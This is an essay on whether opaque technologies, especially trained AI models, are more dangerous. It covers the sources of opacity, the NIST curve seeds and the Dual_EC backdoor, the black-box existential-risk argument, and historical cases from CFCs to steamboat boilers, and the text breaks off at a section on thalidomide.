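# Whether Opaque Technologies Are More Dangerous, and What That Means for Regulation

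## What it means for a technology to be opaque

A technology is opaque to a person who cannot see, or cannot understand, how it works. A credit score is opaque to a borrower if the lender keeps the formula secret, and some artificial intelligence (AI) models are opaque even to the engineers who built them. Many people argue that powerful systems nobody understands are unusually dangerous, and lawmakers have begun to act on this worry. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) traces transparency requirements, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, to the opacity of certain AI systems. The question of whether opacity makes a technology more dangerous predates the debate over AI and applies to drugs and aircraft as much as to software. It is hard to answer because the word "opaque" covers several conditions. According to *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), calls for transparency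 often overlook where the opacity comes from. This matters because the remedy depends on the source.

### Opaque to whom, and for what

Much of the philosophical work starts from a definition that Paul Humphreys gave in 2009 in writing about computer simulations in science. He proposed that a process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes an element to be a step between input and output, and calls it relevant if the person can cite it to explain a later step or the final result. On this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time.

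Zednik adds that different people need to know different things about a system, and gives the example of a bank's loan-scoring program. The teller needs to know which boxes to fill in and which number to pass to the back office. An engineer who maintains the program needs to know which internal quantities turn an applicant's details into a score, and how to change them. A regulator needs to find out whether the program complies with discrimination law. The program can therefore be clear enough to the teller but opaque to the engineer, even though the engineer knows far more about it, because the engineer's job requires more. A system is opaque, then, when a given person cannot see or cannot understand its workings well enough for a given purpose.

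### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque, and many later writers build on them. Each reason can be tested on the loan score.

Suppose first that the score is a simple sum: points for income, minus points for missed payments. The bank knows the table of points but refuses to publish it. This kind of opacity is secrecy, where someone knows how a technology works and withholds that knowledge. Publishing the table would remove the opacity. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) classes COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as opaque in this way. Its maker protects it as a trade secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could assess its method if given access.

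Now suppose the bank does publish a page of regression coefficients, which a statistician can read but most applicants cannot. This is an expertise gap. More documents will not close it, because the applicant needs someone to interpret the ones she has.

In the last version, the score is produced by a large neural network, a program whose internal numbers are set by training on data. The bank gives everything to the statistician, who can recompute any applicant's score exactly but still cannot explain why it came out as it did. This is inherent opacity, which remains even for experts with full access because the system is too complex or because nobody designed its details by hand.

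Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), distinguishes almost the same three sources of opacity and regards deliberate secrecy as the most consequential. He argues that companies that say their systems are too complex to explain are often protecting a design choice that suits them. In Rost's view, the most advanced AI models are different, because an overseer with full access to a model's weights and training logs still can't find out what they need to know. The two positions are compatible, since Cofone's main example is an insurer's forecasting tool, and Rost agrees that disclosure would fix most of what is wrong with a tool like COMPAS. Rost also offers his pattern only as a hypothesis, drawn from six cases that he rated alone. A single product can also be opaque for more than one reason. A company's unpublished neural network is secret from the public and inherently opaque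 to the company, so a court that orders the company to open its files may still be unable to learn how the network works.

### Written programs and trained networks

Some systems remain opaque even with full access because of how they were made. A programmer who writes a loan-scoring program by hand, by contrast, might include a line that refuses anyone with three missed payments in the past year. The line has a purpose, and someone who disagrees with it can find it in the file and delete it. Large programs run to millions of lines, too many for one person to read, but a team can divide the reading, and someone wrote each line for a reason.

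A neural network does simple arithmetic. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this through many layers. The developers choose the layout, the training method and the data but, as Zednik stresses, not the weights. These typically start out random. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the errors are small, and the developers have a file of numbers. Whatever the network has learned about missed payments has no line of its own in that file, and may be spread over thousands of weights that also contribute to other things. Because the weights interact, the effects of changing one are very hard to foresee.

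Humphreys has extended his analysis to such networks. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he finds opacity both in how a network builds its model of the data during training and in the representation it ends up with.

Training alone does not make a system opaque. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that small trained models may be perfectly transparent. They call a system opaque in practice if a competent person could follow any part of it but could not get through all the parts before the next version arrives, and opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. They think virtually everything trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways. The claim that these systems are opaque in principle is the weaker one. Humphreys did define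 an "essential" opacity, in which a person cannot possibly know the relevant steps, but Zednik points out that the impossibility is practical and depends on time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore reduce this opacity, and interpretability research attempts to do so by trying to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

People can thus see every part of a technology and still understand little of it. *Grounds for trust* (2019), a paper on the philosophy of computer simulation, distinguishes having access to the steps of a process from being able to survey them. A person with a neural network on their own computer has complete access to it. But reading a network of a billion weights, which is small by current standards, would take about 32 years at one weight per second, and the reader would understand the network no better at the end. According to *Liability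 regimes in the age of AI*, even the creators of an AI system may examine its code, trained parameters and datasets and find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision. This makes it harder for injured people to prove in court what caused the harm.

Still, people can know a great deal about a system that nobody can explain. Cofone observes that engineers can report what data went in and how often the outputs are wrong. Testers can also evaluate a system from its inputs and outputs alone, which is called black-box testing.

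### What may be hidden

The opacity described so far is that of a system's mechanism, the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. Other things about a system can be hidden while its mechanism is visible, and vice versa.

One thing people may not know about a technology is how it will behave in conditions that nobody has tried. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose image-recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard checks the video and no harm follows. But the service could not have known beforehand which scenes would fool the system, so it could not avoid using the system on them. Knowing how a technology works often helps people make such predictions, but does not guarantee that they can. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere very well but cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now.

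A technology's effects can also be hidden. Cofone's example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who do not, so the reversal rate is not a direct measure of the tool's error rate, but it would have given a regulator ample reason to investigate. The figures were in the company's records, and a regulator could have understood them without knowing how the tool made its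 forecasts.

The least obvious kind of missing information is the origin or purpose of a design, and cryptography has the clearest examples. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, equations on which computers can do a kind of arithmetic that is easy to carry out and, on a well-chosen curve, impractical to reverse. The certificates securing much of the web use them, according to the cryptographer Valsorda. The curves have the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, calculated modulo a large prime number. The full specification was public, including how to derive *b* by putting a certain "seed" number through a scrambling function. But nobody outside knew where the seeds had come from. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had supplied them without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA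 curve origins* (2026) recounts. This raised the fear that the agency knew of some rare class of weak curves and had tried seeds until one produced such a curve.

*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reports that a cryptographer wrote to Jerry Solinas of the NSA in 2014 to ask where the curves' seeds came from. Solinas replied that they came from scrambling a humorous English sentence that he could no longer remember. Disclosure could not have helped by then, because the people who had once known the answer had forgotten it. This is why the "at time t" in Humphreys's definition of opacity matters. Solinas died in 2023. In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, showed that he had misremembered and that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The seed of the most widely used curve, P-256, was the 1,842nd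 candidate from a run started on 16 August 1997.

Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* and worked out what it rules out. Even if the NSA had been free to pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and then any of the first 16 usable curves from each, it would have had about a billion curves to choose from. The most developed theory of how the agency might have planted a weakness requires around a thousand billion billion. The calculation allows for 16 curves because about half of the usable seeds never appeared in the standard, for reasons nobody has worked out. The finding clears the selection process of suspicion, but it cannot exclude a weakness in elliptic curves generally.

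Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating the unpredictable numbers from which computers make secret keys. NIST adopted it as a standard in 2006. The whole algorithm was public, including two points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, that the NSA had provided. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains how whoever chose those points could predict the generator's output. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs a value taken from the point *sQ* and takes its next secret number from the point *sP*. Suppose that whoever chose the points kept a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can reconstruct *sQ* from an output with at most 65,536 guesses, then multiply it by *d* to get *sP*, which gives the next secret number and all the later output. Without *d*, the calculation is infeasible.

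Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, announced this possibility in 2007. NIST answered that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the standard. In 2013 newspapers reported on classified memos that appeared to confirm the NSA had engineered the weakness. By then the algorithm was the default in BSAFE, a widely sold software library. Since *d* has never become public, a research team that included Bernstein replaced the points in several such libraries with their own, for which they knew *d*. Against one version of BSAFE, they recovered the generator's secret state from an encrypted web connection in under three seconds. NIST (2014) dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence. When the final version followed a year later, NIST still wrote only of "concerns that it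 might contain a weakness." Cook states as fact that the NSA inserted a back door. Nobody has produced *d* to prove it, but the mathematics shows that a trapdoor was possible, and the reported memos make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

### Danger

In both cases the NSA supplied unexplained numbers for a public standard, so an outsider in 2006 could not have told from the missing explanation alone which deserved suspicion. Opacity and danger are separate properties. The curves proved harmless despite their opaque origin, and a chainsaw is dangerous even though anyone can see how it works.

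The danger of a technology is the chance that it causes harm multiplied by the size of the harm, added up over the ways it can go wrong. A machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten people has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, the same as a plant with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten thousand. Opacity is not part of this formula, so it can make a technology more dangerous only by raising the chance of harm, for instance because engineers miss a fault, or the size of the harm, because the fault continues for years before anyone finds it. Opacity can also make estimates of the danger less accurate without changing the danger itself.

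By this measure the machine and the plant are equally dangerous, but a regulator has good reason to treat them differently. If a thousand of the machines are in use, one will fail in a typical year, investigators will find out why, and the makers will correct the rest. Nobody gets that chance with the plant. If the true probability of an accident is one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, the danger is a hundred times greater than anyone thought, yet the plant could run for a century without an accident to reveal the mistake. Catastrophic harm is harm so large or irreversible that nobody can accept it as a lesson for next time. Where such harm is possible, the estimate of the danger has to be right before the first failure, so it has to rest on something other than a record of failures.

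## The argument that powerful systems nobody understands are unusually dangerous

Knowledge of how a system works could substitute for a record of failures, and people have worried since the early decades of computing about machines whose makers lack that knowledge. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the example of an IBM checkers program that adjusted its strategy based on past games. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he warned that a machine could work so fast that they would understand it only after it had finished, too late to prevent a disaster. He compared its users to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and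 nearly drowns because he does not know how to stop it.

The philosopher Margaret Boden used the same fable in 1977. She wrote that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" if people wanted to keep control. In 1996 Blay Whitby, who wrote on the ethics of AI, applied the worry to neural networks. He observed that engineers can test a network on many cases and know that it works, but normally cannot know exactly how.

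### The common view and its caveats

Both passages appear in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The post attempts to summarize what many people in the field believed about transparency and safety. On this view, black-box testing can give some confidence that a system will behave as intended, but people who can also inspect its inner workings have more ways to check it. For example, they may be able to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which can expose rare bugs that testing would probably miss. But many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. A program of handwritten logical rules is usually easier to inspect than one that learned from data, but developers use programs that learn far more often.

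MIRI then questioned whether logic-based systems are always easier to understand than statistical ones. A program with 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a statistical model with 200 parts, but it is not obvious which is clearer when each has 100,000. The label "logic-based" may therefore be a poor guide to how well people can understand a particular system. Their understanding also depends on the interface they use to inspect it. In 1988 an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, partly because of an unclear interface on its missile system.

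The common view is that engineers have more ways to find faults in a system when they can look inside it. This does not mean that an opaque system has more faults to begin with, or that its faults will do much damage.

### The four premises

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has turned the worry into a more ambitious argument. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out the case that very powerful technology nobody understands is an unprecedented source of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity as a whole. It has four premises:

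1. Until now, people have developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
2. Developers of AI systems (as of 2024) start with a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms it ends up using.
3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely than well-understood ones to have consequences that nobody wants.
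4. If such systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

Grace and colleagues also list two counterarguments. First, people may often have developed technology without understanding it. Drug development, for example, seems to involve much trial and error. Second, even if opacity makes a technology unusually risky, the risk to humanity as a whole could still be negligible, because the harm might be small in scale. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a shorter version of the argument. Its historical counterexample is biological products, which people have used and improved without deep knowledge of how they work. For eight of the ten arguments, the list names people who have spoken favourably of them, but it names nobody for this one, despite the argument's long history.

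AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a poll in which about 570 people estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, before and after reading one argument. The black-box argument was among the least effective at raising their estimates. This is no evidence that the argument is false, because the poll was poor at identifying good arguments. A decoy argument that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production ranked third for how compelling people found it.

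### What follows from the premises

The description of how developers make AI systems is broadly right for neural networks, provided that "do not understand" means "do not fully understand". The claim about history is more doubtful, but the argument depends on it less. It supports calling this lack of understanding "unprecedented", as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also has. If people have relied on many technologies before anyone understood them, AI is less novel, but it could be just as dangerous. The record of those earlier technologies would even be useful evidence of how often technologies that nobody understands go wrong.

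The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that systems nobody understands are more likely to go wrong. Grace and colleagues state it without evidence. The best reason to believe it comes from ordinary engineering. John Fox, a researcher on safety-critical AI whom MIRI quotes, pointed out in 1993 that many branches of engineering have strong design theories, which let designers predict how and under what conditions something will fail before they build it. An engineer who knows the properties of steel can calculate the load at which a beam will buckle, but someone who has trained a neural network usually can't calculate its limits and has to look for them by testing it.

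Fox also saw a weakness in the usual safety methods, including mathematical proof. They all depend on the design team foreseeing the circumstances in which people will use the system, which he thought unrealistic because so many things can interact. A proof that a program meets its specification does not protect against situations the specification omits. Understanding a mechanism therefore removes one source of surprise, but the circumstances in which it is used can still produce others.

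Even if opacity does make failure more likely, it follows only that an opaque system is more dangerous than a well-understood one that does the same job. If a well-understood machine has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of causing a disaster, an opaque machine with ten times the risk still has only a one-in-a-hundred-million chance. Calling the opaque machine dangerous in absolute terms requires knowing roughly what the starting risk was. The premise about power does not provide this, because the unwanted consequences of any powerful technology may be catastrophic, whether or not anyone understands it.

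Wiener's checkers program shows that opacity is not enough for catastrophe, because the danger also depends on what a program controls. The program's tactics could surprise its own programmer, but it could only choose moves in a board game, and the worst result was a lost game. The same learning method would have been far more worrying in a program that controlled missiles, a use Wiener also discussed. He warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

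### Catastrophe without opacity

A well-understood technology can also threaten catastrophe. Physicists know how nuclear weapons work, and one that explodes as designed can destroy a city. In its list of arguments, AI Impacts uses nuclear weapons as an example of dangerous competition, in which each side's best strategy puts everyone at risk, and understanding the physics better would not remove that danger.

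Bomb designers have not always understood their weapons so well. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, Castle Bravo, at Bikini. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the scientists had not realised how much the lithium in the new fuel would add to the explosion. In this case, not understanding the mechanism made the technology more harmful. But *Castle Bravo* also puts the explosion at a thousand times the power of the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, so even the 6 megatons that the designers expected would have been about 400 times as powerful. A correct prediction would have spared many of the people exposed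 to the fallout, but the weapon would have been much the same.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a different kind of counterexample. They are small, simple molecules. CFC-11, one of the most common, has one carbon atom, one fluorine atom and three chlorine atoms. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foams. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1995), people thought CFCs were ideal for the environment because they were stable and non-toxic. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of them in the air all the way from Britain to Antarctica. Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes his conclusion, published in 1973, that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

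In the same year the chemist Sherwood Rowland proposed to study what eventually became of these molecules, as Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recounts. He and Mario Molina published their answer in 1974. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift about for decades until some of them rise above most of the ozone layer, to 25 or 30 kilometres. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom, which sets off two reactions:

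Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), then loses it to a free oxygen atom. Both steps produce ordinary oxygen (O₂), which does not block the same ultraviolet light. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can repeat the process, and Rowland and Molina calculated that one atom could remove about 100,000 ozone molecules. Industry was then releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

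Chemists had already measured how CFC-11 absorbs ultraviolet light and how quickly chlorine reacts with the gases in the stratosphere. Nobody had connected these facts to the question of where CFC molecules went after their release. The molecules seemed safe in a kitchen because they were stable, and that stability allowed them to reach the ozone layer.

Even after Rowland and Molina had found the right mechanism, they underestimated the damage. They expected continued use of CFCs to deplete the ozone layer by many percent over several decades. In 1985 researchers at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen from 300–320 units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Rowland and Molina, explains in *The Ozone Hole* (2004) that five conditions had to coincide for the ozone hole to form, including temperatures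 below about −80 °C, chemical reactions on the surface of ice particles, and the return of sunlight after the polar night. He found it unsurprising that nobody had predicted the hole, and concluded that measurement is critical.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer ...* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulation in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In reality, governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals and later tightened the agreement to ban the most dangerous ones.

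The black-box argument singles out AI only if "understanding" a technology means knowing the mechanism inside it, and in that sense CFCs were well understood. A defender might fairly reply that CFCs were opaque in the way that matters, because nobody understood what they would do, but this reply would weaken the argument. If understanding a technology includes knowing all its effects on the world, people have seldom understood what they made. The premise about history would then be false, and AI would be one more technology with unknown side effects.

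These examples don't refute the claim that opacity raises the chance of harm. In the same way, smoking causes lung cancer even though some people who never smoke get the disease and most smokers don't. But a regulator who treated opacity as the main sign of danger would have worried about the checkers program and approved the spray can.

### Opacity as a multiplier

A simple sum shows how opacity and power combine. Suppose that faults arise in a system at a certain rate, that people notice some of them in time, and that each fault they miss does the same amount of harm:

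expected harm per year = faults per year × share that escape notice × harm per escape

The numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| System | Faults per year | Share caught | Harm per escape | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 10 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Opaque | 10 | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| Visible, more powerful | 10 | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| Opaque, more powerful | 10 | 50% | 10 | 50 |

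Opacity makes the weaker system five times as dangerous, because people miss five faults a year instead of one. Yet the powerful transparent system is twice as dangerous as the weak opaque one. Opacity multiplies existing danger, so if a missed fault does no harm, as with the checkers program, the danger is zero however many faults people miss.

The calculation also provides the best argument for considering opacity and power together, as Grace and colleagues do. Opacity adds 4 units of harm in the weaker system and 40 in the powerful one, so a regulator with time to examine only one opaque system should choose the powerful one, other things being equal.

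How much harm opacity can add depends on how well people could inspect the system if it were visible. If they would catch 90% of its faults, catching none would multiply the harm by only ten. If they would catch 99.9%, catching none could multiply it by a thousand. Opacity can therefore multiply harm the most in fields where engineers who can see the mechanism find nearly every fault. This calculation treats all missed faults as equally harmful, but a fault in an opaque system may do more damage because it takes longer to trace, so the calculation may understate the danger.

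Nobody knows the true values for most technologies, and it is hard to find them by comparing opaque systems with transparent ones, because opaque systems also tend to be complex and new. Complexity makes a system harder to understand, but it also creates more places for faults to arise. A new system is likely to have faults that nobody has had time to find, even if experts understand how it works. Castle Bravo is hard to interpret for this reason, since the fuel that the scientists misjudged was also new. If opaque systems turned out to have more accidents, some or all of the difference might come from complexity and novelty. A fair comparison would need two systems of similar age, complexity and power that do the same job, with one much better understood than the other.

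Such pairs are scarce, partly because opacity and performance often go together. MIRI cites a 2009 work by Nusser on machine learning in safety-related systems, which found that the methods that predicted best were usually hard to interpret, and that easily interpreted methods usually predicted less well. A buyer may have to choose between an opaque system that makes few mistakes and a clear one that makes more. Suppose the opaque system in the table had only two faults a year instead of ten. People would still miss half of them, but the expected harm would be 1, the same as for the visible system. With one fault a year, the opaque system would be safer.

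## Technologies that were used before anyone understood them

People have often used technologies that nobody understood, and if an opaque system can be safer than a clear one, they may sometimes have been right to do so. In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, the lawyer Matt Scherer (2017) compares opaque AI systems with medicines and argues that not knowing how something works is no reason to ban it. His examples count against the premise that people have so far developed technology largely by understanding its mechanisms, which Grace and colleagues use in their black-box argument.

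### Medicines

Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s without knowing why it worked. The leading theory at the time was that bad-smelling fumes spread disease. Germ theory began to gain acceptance more than half a century later, and nobody discovered viruses for nearly a century. Jenner relied on the observation that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, seemed not to catch smallpox. In 1796 he infected a boy with cowpox and later inoculated him with material from a smallpox sore, and the boy did not get smallpox.

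Many nineteenth-century vaccinators took fluid from one person's blister and put it into the next person's arm, and some of them passed on syphilis with it. If they had known that germs cause disease, they would have had reason to expect this danger. But smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, so the vaccine was still worth having.

Doctors still prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, especially in psychiatry. Scherer gives the example of tricyclic antidepressants, which seem to help with both depression and nerve pain, though pharmacologists have only hypotheses about how.

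The share of drugs that count as poorly understood depends on the definition. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* estimates that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target, the molecule in the body on which a drug acts, and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classified the new drugs that American and European regulators approved between 2013 and 2023. The mechanism was unclear for 49 of the 583 drugs approved in the United States (8%) and 12 of the 424 approved in Europe (3%). Most of the 49 had not been approved in Europe. Lau and Seifert suggest that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more willing than European regulators to accept treatments that scientists do not fully understand.

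Scientists can therefore name at least a target for most medicines, which gives the premise some support. But these figures reflect what scientists know today, and many drugs were in use long before their targets were known. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Knowing a drug's target also doesn't fully explain how the drug works. Project Syndicate's *Old Methods for New Drugs* compares this to a watch, which nobody can explain merely by listing its parts. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the FDA requires neither kind of knowledge to approve a drug that is safe and has some benefit. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, entered clinical trials in the 1980s, and scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

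### Whether knowing the cause of a disease helps

Only about one in ten drug programmes that reach clinical trials ends in approval. If understanding matters, drugs aimed at a known cause of disease should fail less often, and we can check this using genetics. If people born with a less active version of a gene tend not to get a disease, the gene probably helps to cause it, and a drug that blocks the gene's product has a good chance of working.

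In 2015, Nelson and colleagues found genetic support for 2% of the drug mechanisms in preclinical research but 8.2% of those behind approved drugs, according to *Human genetics as a model for target validation*. They estimated that such support roughly doubled the chance of success. King, Davis and Degner (2019) repeated the work with newer data in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* and found that the chance more than doubled where researchers knew which gene was responsible.

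Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) published a later, higher estimate in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, using 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. Among pairings that reached human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to a marketed drug as those without it. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from a database of inherited disorders, where the responsible gene is usually clearest.

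Most of this genetic evidence was found after the drug programmes had begun, so few of the developers can have succeeded because they had it. The comparison shows that programmes aimed at a real cause did better, whether or not anyone knew at the time that the cause was real. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that it remains unclear how much a company gains by using genetic evidence to choose its targets. However, King and colleagues found that evidence from single-gene disorders matched past successes and also predicted later ones.

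The results are also more about whether drugs work than whether they are safe. Genetic support made the most difference in the second and third phases of trials, which test whether a drug treats the disease, and the least in the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Even for effectiveness, the benefit is limited. If one in ten ordinary programmes succeeds, a 2.6-fold advantage would still leave about three in four genetically supported programmes failing.

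### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats are a harder case for the premise than medicine is. Drugs act on bodies that nobody designed, so a defender of the premise could accept all this and call medicine a special case, but people designed and built every part of a steamboat.

The first commercially successful steamboat began running in 1807. Boats on the Mississippi and Ohio had to push against strong currents, so their builders used high-pressure engines. Each boiler was an iron drum, typically a quarter of an inch thick or less, with tubes called flues that carried hot gas from the fire through the water. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that typically only an inch of water covered the flues, and that pressures were between 50 and 125 pounds per square inch at first but rose to more than 200 by the mid-1850s. By one older estimate, explosions killed about 3,270 people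 in the United States between 1816 and 1848. The economist David Denault reviewed the records in 1993 and counted 2,221 over roughly the same period.

Boatmen knew that boilers often exploded when the water in them was low, but they disagreed about why. Some thought the water broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Others blamed electricity, or thought cold water flashed into steam when it touched red-hot iron. In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The Treasury then gave money for experiments to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts. This was the first time the federal government had paid for private research, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

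The Institute's investigators built two boilers, a small glass one that let them watch the water and a larger iron one. They found that water did not turn into explosive hydrogen. When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more. They also took test boilers to an abandoned quarry and raised the pressure slowly. The boilers exploded, although many boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst one. A second team measured how heat weakened iron and copper.

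The investigators reported in 1836, but only 500 separate copies were printed and few people on the rivers knew of the report. Congress acted after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people. The law it passed that year, the first federal safety regulation, required inspections twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should check. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 a visit, the inspector's only income from the work. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes many of these inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent.

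A second law, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service and required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Because water barely compresses, a weak boiler would leak or split without the violence of a steam explosion. The law also required stamped iron plate, an adequate water supply and a safety valve in a locked case, so that nobody could hold the valve shut to get more speed. Inspectors could license engineers and pilots. The law also capped working pressure. Langlois and colleagues give the limit as 110 pounds per square inch and Bernhardt gives it as 150, but Bernhardt found that boats usually ran at 175 to 200.

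Langlois and colleagues compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance people travelled. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Averaging their yearly rates gives these figures:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1833–37 | 23 | 221 |
| 1847–51 | 9 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

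The rate of steamboat explosions had fallen by about 80% before the law of 1852 passed. After allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues found that the law of 1838 had no effect and the law of 1852 had a large one. They estimate that without the second law, the rate would have been more than four times as high in 1853 and about 1.7 times as high in 1860. Equipment that spread at about the same time may explain some of this difference. On older boats the engine drove the water pumps, so the pumps stopped when the boat docked. The fire kept burning, and the water boiled down until the flues were bare. In the years before 1852, many owners installed a separate "doctor" pump, which kept the boilers full while the boat was docked.

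These figures show that most of the improvement on the western rivers came earlier than a common account of the period suggests. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) uses boilers to argue that when inventions run ahead of science, accidents increase until science catches up. She writes that safety fixes failed because engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler, and that accident rates fell rapidly only well after the middle of the century. That timing may be right for steam power as a whole. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government-funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Their statistics do not test this, and the research reached few boatmen before the government circulated 10,000 copies of a new report in 1849.

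Better science did not lead directly to a better device, either. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the Franklin Institute's experiments, concluded that a safety device should detect heat. The inventor Cadwallader Evans used this idea in his "safety guard", which sounded an alarm when a piece of alloy melted. The Treasury had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Bernhardt writes that it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it "humbug", and it was no longer in use by the early 1860s.

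Stronger boilers and pressure tests lasted longer as safety measures. A boiler bursts when the steam pushes harder than the iron can bear, whatever raised the pressure or weakened the metal. A builder who knows only this can make the boiler stronger than normal use requires, which protects against causes that nobody has identified. Boatbuilders understood this much, and they could explain the purpose of every part, which the makers of a neural network cannot do for its weights. The premise of Grace and colleagues is therefore closer to the truth for steamboats than for aspirin. But boatbuilders kept building steamboats for decades without understanding the mechanism that mattered most for safety.

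Deaths rose at first even as travel became safer, because traffic grew faster than safety improved. Multiplying each year's death rate by the distance travelled that year gives about 30 deaths in 1825 and 256 in 1850.

### Thalidomide

Scherer thinks society can tolerate poorly understood drugs because testing "very likely" exposes their hidden dangers before they go on sale. When an AI system cannot explain its decisions, he recommends that its developers test it more thoroughly than earlier software, though he expects the cost to favour large companies. Thalidomide shows that a danger can remain hidden after testing.

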